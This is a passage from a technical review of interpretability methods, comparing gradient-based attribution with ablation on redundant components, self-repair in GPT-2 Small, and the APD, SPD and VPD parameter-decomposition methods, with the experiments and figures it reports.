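Ye concludes that the Bloats compensate for one another. The same pattern could arise without compensation, because the metric counts an answer as correct only if every number in the list is right. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that a network that simply adds up contributions can look redundant when the metric is its final decision. Suppose two units each contribute 2 on one input and −1 on a matched input, and the network answers yes if the sum is above zero. On the first input the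 sum is 4, and ablating either unit leaves 2, so the answer stays yes until both are gone. On the matched input the sum is −2, and ablating either unit leaves −1, so the answer stays no. Patching either unit alone from the first input into the matched one makes the sum 1 and flips the answer, even though the units do not interact in the sum. Measuring logits as well as accuracy would show whether Ye's networks work like this.

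Whether the gradient ranking is inverted, as Ye's title describes it, depends on whether it is meant to rank components individually or as groups. It was wrong about individual components, since each Bloat was nearly dispensable on its own, but it may have been right about groups. On sorting, ablating the top two Bloats lowered the score by 25.4 points and ablating the top two Heroes lowered it by 13.9, which matches the gradient's order. On reversal, where the gradient agreed much better with single ablations, the drops were 36.4 points for the Heroes and 10.1 for the Bloats. These four figures are averages, and the results vary widely between networks, so the change in order between the two tasks is suggestive at best.

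Redundant groups do not always have large gradients. In min(1, a + b) with a = b = 1, either input can be removed without changing the output, but both gradients are zero. Ye's Bloats probably have large gradients partly because of their position, since the average gradient length of heads in the second layer was more than three times that in the last. Testing whether gradient length picks out important groups would require ablating random groups of the same size from the same layers for comparison.

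### Self-repair in language models

McGrath and colleagues reported in 2023 that ablating an attention layer in a language model caused later layers to change their behaviour and partly compensate. They called this the Hydra effect, but researchers now usually call it self-repair.

In the standard example, GPT-2 Small performing the John-and-Mary task, three heads called name movers write the correct name to the output. According to *Conditional Co-Ablation*, ablating all three changes the logit difference by only 0.28 from its original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the single ablations.

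The paper's method, CoAx, looks for backups by ablating each remaining head twice, once in the intact model and once with the name movers already removed. It rates each head by how much its effect grows. This identified the eight backups with a score of 0.941, compared with 0.603 for single zero ablations and 0.5 for chance. The result depended on which heads were removed first, since the score fell to 0.40 when the researchers instead removed other groups of three heads that did about as much damage at a similar depth.

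A gradient version did almost as well. Comparing AtP* estimates from before and after removing the name movers gave 0.938, while AtP* in the intact model alone gave 0.665. In this case the gradient missed the backups because the researchers took it in the intact model, where the backups were inactive. When they took it in both states, the approximation itself introduced very little error.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues use interactions to explain why removing and restoring the same head can give very different scores. The gap between the two scores is the interaction between the head and everything that bypasses it. For one of the name movers, restoring the head in a corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.575, but removing it from a normal run lowers the difference by only 0.294, because the rest of the model already produces most of the difference in the normal run.

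Their measurements also complicate the idea of a backup, because the label covers both heads that contribute more after the name movers are ablated and heads that do the same job all along. Four of the eight backup heads behave much like name movers, and ablating the name movers changes the effects of three of those four by at most 0.02. After the same ablation, one other backup head's contribution rises from 0.05 to 0.31, and another goes from hurting the task by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24.

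The effect of a whole group of components can change sign in the same way. Replacing the outputs of the 26 heads in the published circuit with values from a corrupted prompt lowers the logit difference by 4.75, while replacing all 144 heads lowers it by only 3.68. Replacing the other 118 heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit has already been replaced. The importance of those 118 heads is therefore undefined without specifying which other heads are intact.

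### Backups and counterweights

The most systematic earlier study of self-repair, by Rushing and Nanda, found it noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does have one. In their account, later components counteract the earlier component all the time, rather than switching on after an ablation, and ablating the earlier component removes this opposition.

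Ablating the earlier component can't distinguish the two accounts. If the backup in M = a + ReLU(1 − a) is replaced with 1 − 2a/3, it is still 0 at a = 1.5 and 1 at a = 0, so all the ablations in the table give the same results. Halfway between, at a = 0.75, the ReLU backup contributes 0.25 and the linear one contributes 0.5. With the linear backup, M has a slope of 1/3, so the first-order estimate of the effect of ablating a is −0.5, which is exact. The gradient already includes any compensation that is proportional to the change, so the estimate fails only for compensation that starts at a threshold.

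Ahmad and colleagues therefore ablated neurons gradually. They tested four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed in a single attribute. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the preference for the right verdict. They changed the values of these neurons in steps, from those on one statement to those on the other. At each step, they measured how much various later neurons and directions contributed to the verdict.

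Of the 81 later directions tested, 68 responded reliably, 52 working against the main neurons and 16 working with them. In Gemma-2-9B, one neuron lowered the preference for the right verdict by 2.1 in the intact model but raised it by 3.9 once the main neurons were fully reversed. For the typical direction, a straight line fitted at three steps predicted the contributions at two intermediate steps to within 9% of the range. In terms of the interaction formula, each later direction's interaction with the main neurons grows at a constant rate as the main neurons change.

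This is good evidence that much compensation in these models is proportional, at least for changes between two values that the neurons normally take. It doesn't establish a single explanation for self-repair. The response levelled off beyond the normal range, and a zero ablation can fall outside that range. Ahmad and colleagues chose the directions for promoting or suppressing words for truth and falsehood, which could leave out other kinds of backup. In GPT-2 Small, three of the ten heads they could test on the John-and-Mary task did not follow a straight line.

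### Local geometry against joint ablation

Ji and colleagues made the largest comparison so far between derivatives and joint ablations in one model. They started from singular learning theory, which describes a trained network by how far its parameters can move without changing its predictions. A component is tightly constrained if many small changes to its weights would disturb the predictions, and one might expect ablating such a component to do a lot of damage. They tested this in Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter language model, at 154 points in its training. The model had to close nested brackets, and the metric was the logit of the right closing bracket minus that of a wrong one.

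The eight attention heads in the first layer were strongly redundant for part of training. The table shows how much the logit difference fell under zero ablation.

| Training step | Sum of eight single ablations | Joint ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | −0.08 | 1.38 |
| 32,000 | 0.08 | 2.80 |
| 64,000 | 0.70 | 2.79 |
| 143,000 | 1.33 | 1.56 |

At step 32,000, ablating the first layer's heads one at a time suggests that they do nothing, but ablating all eight together removes most of the intact model's logit difference of 3.55. By the end of training, the single effects add up to nearly the joint effect, although the intact model's logit difference has barely changed. A behaviour can therefore stay the same while the redundancy behind it largely disappears.

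The baseline matters for groups as it does for single units. In a separate test at the end of training, zeroing all eight heads lowered the logit difference by 1.78, but replacing each head's output with its average at that position lowered it by only 0.14. Most of the group's contribution on this task therefore comes from the heads' average outputs, which do not vary from one input to another.

Ji and colleagues measured local sensitivity by summing the diagonal of each head's Fisher matrix and adding the results for the eight heads. Changes in this total from one checkpoint to the next correlated at 0.71 with changes in the summed effects of single ablations, measured by KL divergence, and at 0.03 with changes in the effect of joint ablation, measured by the logit difference. When both effects are measured by the logit difference, the correlations are 0.22 and 0.03, and their uncertainty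 ranges overlap. Local sensitivity still tracks the effects of single ablations more closely than the effect of joint ablation, as expected, but the evidence is much weaker than the first pair of correlations suggests.

There is a mathematical reason to doubt that adding up local geometry could reveal redundancy. Take a loss of (u + v)², where u and v are changes to two parameters. With v fixed at zero, any change to u raises the loss, and vice versa. If both can change, a rise in one can cancel a fall in the other, so the pair is less constrained than its members considered one at a time. Ji and colleagues prove that for a quadratic loss the joint figure never exceeds the sum of the individual figures, and for the eight heads it was 5.8% lower. Redundant components show the opposite pattern under ablation, where the joint effect exceeds the sum of the individual effects.

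Derivatives for pairs of components did better. For 43 pairs, most of them among the first-layer heads, Ji and colleagues compared the local mixed derivative of the logit difference with the interaction they measured by zeroing both components. Over training, the two correlated at 0.36 to 0.45 for the typical pair, depending on the batch of inputs. A related measure of curvature correlated at about 0.15 with the nonlinear part of the interaction after they controlled for the Fisher matrix, the loss and the training step, compared with 0.05 for control pairs. These correlations were computed for each pair across training, so they don't show whether the derivative can be used to identify the pairs that interact most in a trained model. The evidence also comes from one model and one artificial task.

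### Components in different layers

Components in different layers interact partly because an earlier one changes the input to a later one. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, also by Khemais, gives an exact formula for this. It starts from a simple prediction in which every component adds its own term to the residual stream and ablating it removes that term without changing any other. The difference between the real network and this prediction is

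real − predicted = sum of one correction for each ablated layer + cross-layer remainder

The correction for a layer covers the effect of that layer's ablated components on everything recomputed afterwards. It is zero if the researcher ablates only the layer's MLP and otherwise sets up the prediction as Khemais assumes. The remainder appears only when components in more than one layer are ablated. For two layers, it is again a double integral of a mixed second derivative, taken between the intact and the fully edited network.

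The formula is exact but doesn't yet give a useful number for layers that are far apart. Bounding the integral requires knowing how strongly attention in the intervening layers can amplify a change. Khemais derived a limit for a single attention head and found no violations at 12 places in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but has not combined the limits across layers and expects the combined limit to be loose. In the same model, a search for the components behind the John-and-Mary behaviour found a measurable interaction in three of five examples.

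In Khemais's experiments on small transformers, additive predictions tended to match the edited network's behaviour less well when interactions within a layer were larger, with a rank correlation of −0.83 over 39 ablations. There is no known interaction size at which the predictions start to fail. The first 14 ablations seemed to show a clean threshold, but it did not hold in the next 25.

### The cost of testing combinations

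Testing only pairs of components can miss interactions among larger sets. For example, if M = min(1, a + b + c) and all three units are at 1, ablating any one or two of them leaves M at 1, but ablating all three lowers it to 0. The interaction among a larger set is the joint effect of ablating it minus the interactions of all its smaller subsets, counting single effects as interactions of size one. Here, only the interaction among all three units is nonzero.

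GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Testing all pairs of heads is feasible on a small model, but testing all pairs of neurons is not. One layer of Gemma-2-9B has 14,336 neurons, which form about 103 million pairs. Zhang and colleagues took 125 seconds to ablate every neuron in such a layer once, so ablating every pair in one layer at the same rate would take more than ten days.

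Second derivatives reduce the computation needed. One Hessian-vector product gives a component's local interactions with all the others, so 144 products cover every pair of heads in GPT-2 Small. But second derivatives can miss interactions between redundant components. In the table above, the Hessian was zero for both redundant networks.

CoAx needs even less computation because it fixes one group in advance. Scoring the 141 heads other than the name movers takes two ablation tests per head and two shared reference runs, or 284 evaluations. When the group is removed, a head's effect changes by exactly the sum of all its interactions with members of the group, from pairs up to the full set. The sum doesn't show which members are responsible, and interactions of opposite sign can cancel. The method also requires a group to start from. The researchers who first mapped the circuit in GPT-2 Small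 found the backups only by ablating whole groups of heads, guided by a hypothesis about what those heads did.

Another approach is to learn interactions from random changes. COAR's linear fit leaves interactions out by design. Laatu and colleagues instead train a small, smooth network to approximate how a larger model responds to small random changes. They then use the small network's mixed second derivatives to score pairs and its mixed third derivatives to score triples. They applied this to a model that classifies jets, which are sprays of particles from collisions, and scored up to 32 input particles per jet. They have not tried it on a model's internal units.

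For the deepest models, the imitation explained about 99% of the typical variation in one architecture and 85 to 88% in another. Laatu and colleagues also compared the pair scores with a physical measure of how particles share energy. For jets with two main branches, the rank correlation was about 0.3 in the first architecture and near zero in the second. This comparison tests whether the model's interactions resemble known physics, but not whether the scores predict what happens when two particles are removed.

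The imitation also saves less computation than it seems to. Fitting it took 50,000 altered copies of each jet. With 32 particles, ablating every single particle, pair and triple would take 5,488 runs, and adding every group of four would bring the total to 41,448. Learning the interactions from the imitation needs fewer runs only once groups of five are included, or when there are many more components. Even then, small random changes around the intact input can't reveal a backup that switches on only after a large change. For min(1, a + b) near (1, 1), for example, the imitation would be flat, so its mixed derivative would be zero.

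## Gradient and ablation evidence in parameter decomposition

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into new components, rather than using the ones the architecture supplies, such as attention heads and neurons. The new components are chosen so that the network needs only a few of them on any one input. To learn such a split, researchers have to decide at every training step which components each input uses. One group made this decision with gradients in January 2025, with random ablations later that year, and with deliberately damaging ablations in April 2026.

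### Weights as a sum of components

A small network compresses five input features into two hidden numbers and then reconstructs the features from them. Its weight matrix W has two rows and five columns, one column per feature. When only the third feature is present, the other four columns multiply zeros, and setting them to zero would barely change the output. W therefore splits into five matrices with one nonzero column each, and the network needs only one of them for this input. An SVD of W can't produce this split, because it returns at most two components for a matrix with two rows.

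Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, extend the idea to a whole network by writing its parameters as a sum:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

Each P is a parameter component, a vector with one entry for every parameter in the network, so it can span several heads or layers. The components should add up to the network's real weights, each should be simple, and only a few should be necessary for any given input.

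The definition of which components an input needs has to rule out a trivial decomposition. Someone could train a separate network for each training input, call these networks components, and add one last component so that they all sum to the real weights, θ. Each input would then need only its own component to get the right answer, but we would learn nothing from these components about how the real network works. To rule this out, Braun and colleagues require that the output stay the same when any combination of the unneeded components is wholly or partly removed. The trivial components fail this test because leaving in a second input's component would disrupt the answer to the first.

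This definition is based on ablation, but testing every combination of ablations was infeasible, so the first method used gradients to estimate the quantity it had defined.

### Choosing components by gradient

Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), the method that Braun and colleagues introduced, repeats these steps during training:

1. run the network and compute the gradient of every output with respect to the parameters
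2. score each component from these gradients
3. add up the k components with the highest scores and run the network with only those weights
4. adjust the chosen components so that this output moves closer to the original one

The score of component c on input x is

A_c(x) = √( (1/d) Σₒ (∇fₒ(x)·P_c)² )

where d is the number of outputs fₒ. Removing P_c moves the parameters by −P_c, so each term in the brackets is the first-order estimate of what removal does to one output, apart from the sign. The score therefore includes the distance that gradient PCA leaves out. In the earlier network with weights 3 and 0, the component (3, 0) scores 3|x₁| and the unused weight contributes nothing.

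Of the method's two remaining losses, one penalises any difference between the sum of the components and the real weights, and the other penalises components that have a high rank or spread over many layers.

On the network with five features and two hidden numbers, APD found one component per feature. The components' directions were almost exactly right, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, but they had only 89% of the correct length. APD also worked on a harder network that computes x + ReLU(x) for 100 inputs with only 50 neurons, so the functions have to share neurons. Braun and colleagues checked that result by ablation. Removing half the components at random hardly changed the output when they kept the components for the active inputs, but raised the error a lot when they did not. Some components also computed part of a second function.

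In earlier versions of the method, the team also scored components by ablating them one at a time. They noticed little difference from using gradients, but they had compared the two mostly on a small hand-coded network that contains a gate. They still expected pure gradients to fail on larger networks or other architectures, and planned to switch to integrated gradients or, more likely, trained masks. Braun and colleagues name saturated softmaxes as the likely cause of such failures.

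The closed logistic gate shows how such an error would spread through training. Its incoming weight has a gradient score of 0.06, although removing that weight raises the output by 1.99. If 0.06 is too low for the top k, APD runs the network without the weight and gets a large error. Only the selected components receive gradients in that step, so APD corrects the error by training them to do the gate's job. Systematic errors in the scores therefore distort the learned components systematically.

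### Random partial ablation

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD) replaces the gradient score with causal importance, a number q between 0 and 1 for each component and input. A component has importance 0 if one can remove any amount of it without changing the output, and importance 1 if one can remove none of it. SPD multiplies each component by a random mask

m = q + (1 − q)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A component with q = 1 always keeps its full weights. One with q = 0.95 can lose up to 5% of them, and one with q = 0 can lose any amount. Small auxiliary networks learn to predict q, because measuring it directly would take far too many runs.

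To save memory, SPD splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents instead of learning whole parameter vectors. Each subcomponent reads one direction from the matrix's input and writes one direction to its output. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns. Subcomponents that belong together then have to be grouped into full parameter components. The SPD experiments didn't need this step because the right groups were known in advance.

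Training minimises four losses:

- the difference between the sum of the subcomponents and the real weights
- the change in the output when random masks apply to all layers
- the change in the output when random masks apply to one layer at a time, which gives a less noisy training signal
- the sum of qᵖ over all subcomponents, for some positive p, which pushes the importances towards 0

The last two work against each other. Without the penalty on q, the auxiliary networks could declare everything important and never ablate anything.

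A mask m on the closed gate's incoming weight changes the gate's score from −6 to −6m. If q = 0, the random masks raise the output by 0.45 on average, over seven times the gradient estimate of 0.06. This error pushes q up.

Gradients still train the importance scores, but the program computes them in partly ablated networks. When the mask is 0.3, the gate's score is −1.8, where the logistic curve is about 49 times as steep as at −6. Ablation therefore defines what SPD measures and also moves saturated parts of the network to where gradients are informative.

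Random masks also detect redundant pairs that single ablations miss. Suppose M = min(1, a + b) with a = b = 1, and one component produces a while another produces b. Ablating either one alone has no effect. Under SPD the output can fall to q_a + q_b, the sum of the two importances, so it is guaranteed to stay at 1 only if that sum is at least 1. With p below 1, the solution with the lowest penalty gives one component an importance of 1 and the other 0. As with Matryoshka attribution, the scores then don't show that the two could swap roles. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* also points out that a component can be causally important even if the network would repair itself after losing it, so causal importance is not quite the same as dependence.

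SPD recovered the known components of every toy network that APD had been tried on. In the five-feature network, the recovered components were 99% of the correct length. SPD also succeeded on two networks that APD could not handle, one with an extra identity matrix in the middle and one that spreads its functions over three layers. In the network with 100 functions and 50 neurons, APD had split the output matrix into 100 components, roughly one per function, whereas SPD found 50 subcomponents that are always active together and so form a single component.

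These successes are weaker evidence against gradients than they seem, because SPD changed several things at once. It dropped the fixed number k, to which APD was extremely sensitive. It also let gradients reach every component instead of only the chosen ones, and no longer needed the simplicity penalty that had shortened APD's components. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* attributes the improvement to all of these changes as well as to the switch from gradients to ablation, and it attributes APD's mistake on the output matrix to a bad choice of k. Nobody has reported a version of SPD that differs from APD only in how it measures importance.

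### Searching for the most damaging ablation

Random masks rarely produce extreme combinations. Suppose the redundant pair becomes ten components that each contribute 1, so that M = min(1, a₁ + … + a₁₀), and SPD has given all ten an importance of 0. The output changes only if the random masks add up to less than 1, which happens in about one in 3.6 million samples, compared with half of samples for two components. With ten components, training would almost never include such a sample, so all ten would appear unimportant even though ablating all of them removes the whole output.

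*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a method that searches for damaging masks, called adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. It starts with masks in the permitted range between q and 1, changes them by gradient ascent to increase the error, and then trains the decomposition to withstand the resulting masks. Here too, gradients guide the choice of ablation. The search can therefore fail where the gradient is zero. In the example with ten components, the function is flat until the masks add up to less than 1, so gradient ascent has no slope to follow.

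VPD has five losses. It keeps SPD's random masks over the whole network and the penalty on q, and adds the adversarial masks. The subcomponents don't fully reproduce each weight matrix, so VPD treats the remainder as an extra component with importance 0. The masks can remove this component like any other, and VPD penalises its size.

The fifth loss penalises subcomponents that are important too often. It multiplies each qᵖ by the logarithm of one plus that subcomponent's total over the batch. A subcomponent with importance 1 at 14 positions in a batch adds 14 × log₂ 15, or about 55, to the loss, while two that split these positions equally add 2 × 7 × log₂ 8 = 42. Bushnaq and colleagues added this loss because some subcomponents had merged two unrelated computations, one for positive activations and one for negative.

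When VPD decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, about 10,000 subcomponents remained in use. On average, 205 of them, or 2.1%, had an importance above 0 at any one position in the text. The original model's prediction loss was 2.71. Under random masks, the loss rose to 2.84, which the original model had reached after 27% of its training. When the importances served as masks, so that each subcomponent was ablated as far as its importance allowed, the loss was 2.99, which the original model had reached after 9% of its training. The decomposition therefore preserves most of what the model does on ordinary text but loses a good deal of what it learned late in training.

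The decomposition has limited resistance to adversarial masks. The KL divergence from the original predictions rose from 0.83 after 20 steps of the search to 3.8 after 80, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. Ablating some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents therefore destroys the model's behaviour.

It isn't clear how well a good decomposition should resist ablations chosen to change the output. A strong enough search can combine the tiny, irrelevant effects of thousands of inactive components until the output changes, and nearly every component would have to count as important in a decomposition that resisted even this. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a decomposition should withstand the ablations that someone might realistically perform with it. This is sensible for editing a model, but a subcomponent's importance still depends partly on how hard the researchers searched.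 In ordinary ablation, importance similarly depends partly on the choice of baseline.

### Small circuits that fail the adversarial test

The circuits that researchers find depend heavily on the strength of the search. In the sentence "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the subcomponents behind this prediction by learning new importances for this prediction alone, first without random or adversarial masks and then with both.

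| | Pruned without random or adversarial masks | Pruned with both |
|---|---|---|
| Subcomponents in the circuit | 6 | 150 |
| Probability of "her", importances as masks | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Probability of "her", random masks | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Probability of "her", adversarial masks | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six-part circuit is excellent by most standards. It reproduces the prediction and is easy to read. One path carries the femaleness of "princess" forward to "lost", and another detects the verb and suggests a pronoun. The circuit also works when "lady" replaces "princess". But it gives "her" a higher probability than the whole model does, because it omits subcomponents that favour other words. Adversarial masks can switch some of these back on while leaving out whatever normally counteracts them, and the prediction collapses. A 14-subcomponent circuit pruned with random masks also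 collapsed.

Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that much of the work on circuits probably has this flaw, since most methods test a circuit with everything else fully ablated. The circuits from Matryoshka attribution, which favour the right answer far more strongly than the intact model does, fit this description. The six subcomponents are still sufficient for the prediction, so the circuit is wrong only as a complete account of it. The adversarial test also has a weakness, because it can combine subcomponents in proportions that no input produces, as in the example of two neurons patched outside their natural range. A collapse under such masks proves that the omitted parts can matter, but not that they matter on real text.

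The larger circuit is also incomplete, since adversarial masks lower its prediction from 0.586 to 0.443. During pruning it only had to withstand a four-step search, and pruning with a longer search might have kept more subcomponents.

### Gradients between ablation-tested parts

VPD selects the parts of a circuit by ablation but still measures the connections between them with gradients. For a connection from subcomponent u to subcomponent v, Bushnaq and colleagues compute

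score(u → v) = (slope of v's activation with respect to u's) × (u's activation) × (u's causal importance)

A subcomponent's activation is how much of its reading direction is present in the input. Blocking the gradient through every subcomponent other than u isolates the direct effect. The first two factors are then the usual first-order estimate with a baseline of zero.

They acknowledge weaknesses in these scores. Each score describes one input and reduces a possibly complicated relationship to a single number. If the path from u to v runs through a saturated softmax, the gradient systematically underestimates the effect of ablating u. The finished graph records how strongly one part influenced another but not the function that connects them, so even an accurate graph would not explain the computation or let anyone calculate the model's output.

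Direct ablation supports at least one of the strongest connections. The subcomponent with the largest positive score for "her" is in the attention block of the model's last layer, and removing it from the intact model changes the top prediction to "his". This confirms that the subcomponent matters, but it doesn't test the weaker connections or show which connections the gradients missed.

The scores would be more trustworthy if subcomponents combined in simple ways at the neurons, where most of the nonlinearity outside attention occurs. A preliminary study by Bushnaq and colleagues suggests that they interact more simply there than in the worst case, although training doesn't directly optimize for this. They suspect that the masks are responsible. If many subcomponents interacted strongly at the same neuron, removing one would change the effects of the others, making it hard to remove many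 of them in any combination. They consider the evidence far from definitive and have made the nonlinear interactions a priority for later work.

### Grouping subcomponents by gradient or by coactivation

Rank-one subcomponents are often only pieces of a mechanism, so the last step is to group them. One can group them by coactivation, meaning that they are causally important on the same inputs, or by the similarity of their gradients. Mayner's *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms* compared the two methods. It is an unreviewed write-up shared in 2026 on the website of Goodfire, the interpretability company where VPD's lead researchers work.

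Mayner took 20 finished decompositions of small networks with known mechanisms, 15 from SPD and 5 from VPD, and changed only the similarity measure used to group subcomponents. He had predicted that Fisher cosine, which uses gradients of the output to compare how subcomponents affect it, would do better than coactivation. He used the correct number of groups for both measures and scored the results with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match with the known mechanisms and about 0 for chance. He also checked how often a pair from the same mechanism was more similar under each measure than a pair from different mechanisms, where chance is 0.5.

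| Measure of similarity | Match of groups (adjusted Rand index) | Separation of pairs (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Coactivation, continuous importances | 0.99 | 0.997 |
| Coactivation, importance above 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.997 |
| Coactivation, importance above 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| K-FAC | 0.25 | 0.94 |
| Tangent-field | 0.21 | 0.87 |
| Shuffled control | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Fisher cosine | −0.01 | 0.42 |

The result clearly refutes Mayner's prediction, since Fisher cosine did no better than shuffled data and coactivation was nearly perfect. But not every gradient-based measure failed. K-FAC, which also takes into account the activations entering each layer, separated pairs well and reached 0.80 on the VPD networks. Its low average comes from the SPD networks, where the figures imply a mean of about 0.06.

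K-FAC can distinguish pairs of subcomponents from the same mechanism from other pairs well and still group subcomponents badly, because same-mechanism pairs are rare. If 200 subcomponents form 100 mechanisms of two, there are 100 correct pairs and 19,800 wrong ones. With an AUC of 0.94, a correct pair ranks below more than a thousand wrong pairs on average, so a clustering algorithm that joins the most similar subcomponents will join many wrong pairs.

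Fisher cosine has a more specific weakness, which Mayner tested on artificial cases. Output gradients don't distinguish two mechanisms that respond to different inputs but affect the output in the same way. In such cases, coactivation scored 0.48 higher than Fisher cosine when the mechanisms were active independently of each other. The difference was only 0.22 when their activity had a correlation of 0.5, because coactivation is worse at separating mechanisms that are often active together. Across the full range of artificial cases, Fisher cosine scored 0.16 higher than coactivation with a threshold, although the uncertainty range for this difference includes zero.

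On another benchmark, with 27 decompositions built around planted mechanisms, the order reversed. Fisher cosine scored 0.36 and K-FAC 0.31, while both versions of coactivation scored about 0. Mayner doesn't count this as a win for Fisher cosine, because coactivation failed to separate pairs there, with an AUC of 0.47. He had set 0.60 as the minimum for a working baseline before he ran the comparison on the 20 decompositions. This is a reasonable rule for deciding whether one method beats a working version of another. But Fisher cosine would have failed the same threshold on the 20 decompositions, where Mayner counts its failure as a refutation. Applying the threshold also requires knowing the right answer, so a researcher can't use it to check whether coactivation is working on a real language model.

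### Coactivation in a language model

Mayner also compared the measures on VPD's 67-million-parameter model, where the true mechanisms are unknown. His original plan required training and test text from different documents, but the dataset doesn't record which document a passage came from, so this comparison has no result. He then asked a different question, and fixed the procedure before looking at any test results. He used each measure to group the subcomponents into 1,024 clusters, switched clusters on or off to keep varying amounts of the model, and measured the average damage to its predictions.

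Coactivation had the lowest error. The error was higher by 0.0129 with tangent-field, 0.0109 with K-FAC and 0.0113 with Fisher cosine. These differences are large relative to the average error across coactivation, tangent-field and K-FAC on the validation text, which was 0.0080. That average suggests that coactivation's own error was close to zero. A control that ignores the direction of the gradients did better than all three gradient measures, with an error only 0.0070 higher than coactivation's.

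Mayner then tested the clusters behind two behaviours, closing brackets and choosing possessive pronouns. For the prompt "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to", ablating the coactivation clusters lowered the log-probability of "her" by 14.2, dividing its probability by about 1.5 million. Ablating the tangent-field or K-FAC clusters divided it by 5 or 6. Switching on only the selected clusters restored 99.9% of the log-probability for coactivation and practically none for the other two methods.

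These differences are weaker evidence about specific mechanisms than they appear. In the bracket test, ablating the coactivation clusters lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 7.4 more than ablating the tangent-field clusters did, but it also disturbed unrelated text more, by a KL divergence of 6.2. KL divergence can't be negative, so ablating the coactivation clusters must have disturbed unrelated text by at least 6.2, which is severe damage. These clusters may contain components that the model needs for almost everything. A set of components can be necessary for a task without being specific to it, as Li and Subramani found for ordinary circuits.

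### Whether the comparison favours ablation

Mayner's results are good evidence for using coactivation to group the subcomponents of SPD and VPD. They don't show that ablation is generally better than gradients at finding mechanisms, because everything he compared already depended on ablation. SPD and VPD both learn their subcomponents by ablating them, and coactivation uses the importance scores from the same training.

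In the small networks, this nearly guarantees a good result. When SPD succeeds on a two-layer network, each input feature makes one subcomponent in each layer's input matrix important and leaves the rest unimportant. Mayner's correct answer groups the subcomponents that serve the same feature. Two subcomponents that serve the same feature are therefore active together whenever the decomposition has worked, and an index of 0.99 mostly confirms that it did. He also excluded ten output matrices from the VPD networks because they failed a quality check, which is a fair way to test grouping but removes cases where the decomposition had gone wrong. (The correct answers themselves come from the networks' weights, so the test isn't circular.)

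The test on the language model has a similar bias. It measures damage after switching clusters off, and a cluster does best if the model needs all its members on the same inputs. Otherwise, keeping the cluster for one useful member also keeps others that the input doesn't need. The test therefore favors coactivation, which groups subcomponents by whether they are needed on the same inputs, over the gradient measures, which group them by other criteria.

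A fairer comparison would apply the same measures to components that did not come from ablation, such as the directions that Chrisman and colleagues learned from gradients. If coactivation also performed better on those components, with importances measured after they were learned, its advantage could not come from ablation-based training.

Measuring interactions would also help. Two subcomponents coactivate when they matter on the same inputs, which can happen even if their effects just add up. Similarly, the gradients of different heads can rise and fall together without the heads interacting. Mayner planned to test whether subcomponents in the same cluster interact, but the test needed 256 exactly matched pairs in each condition and the coactivation clusters provided none, so there is no result.
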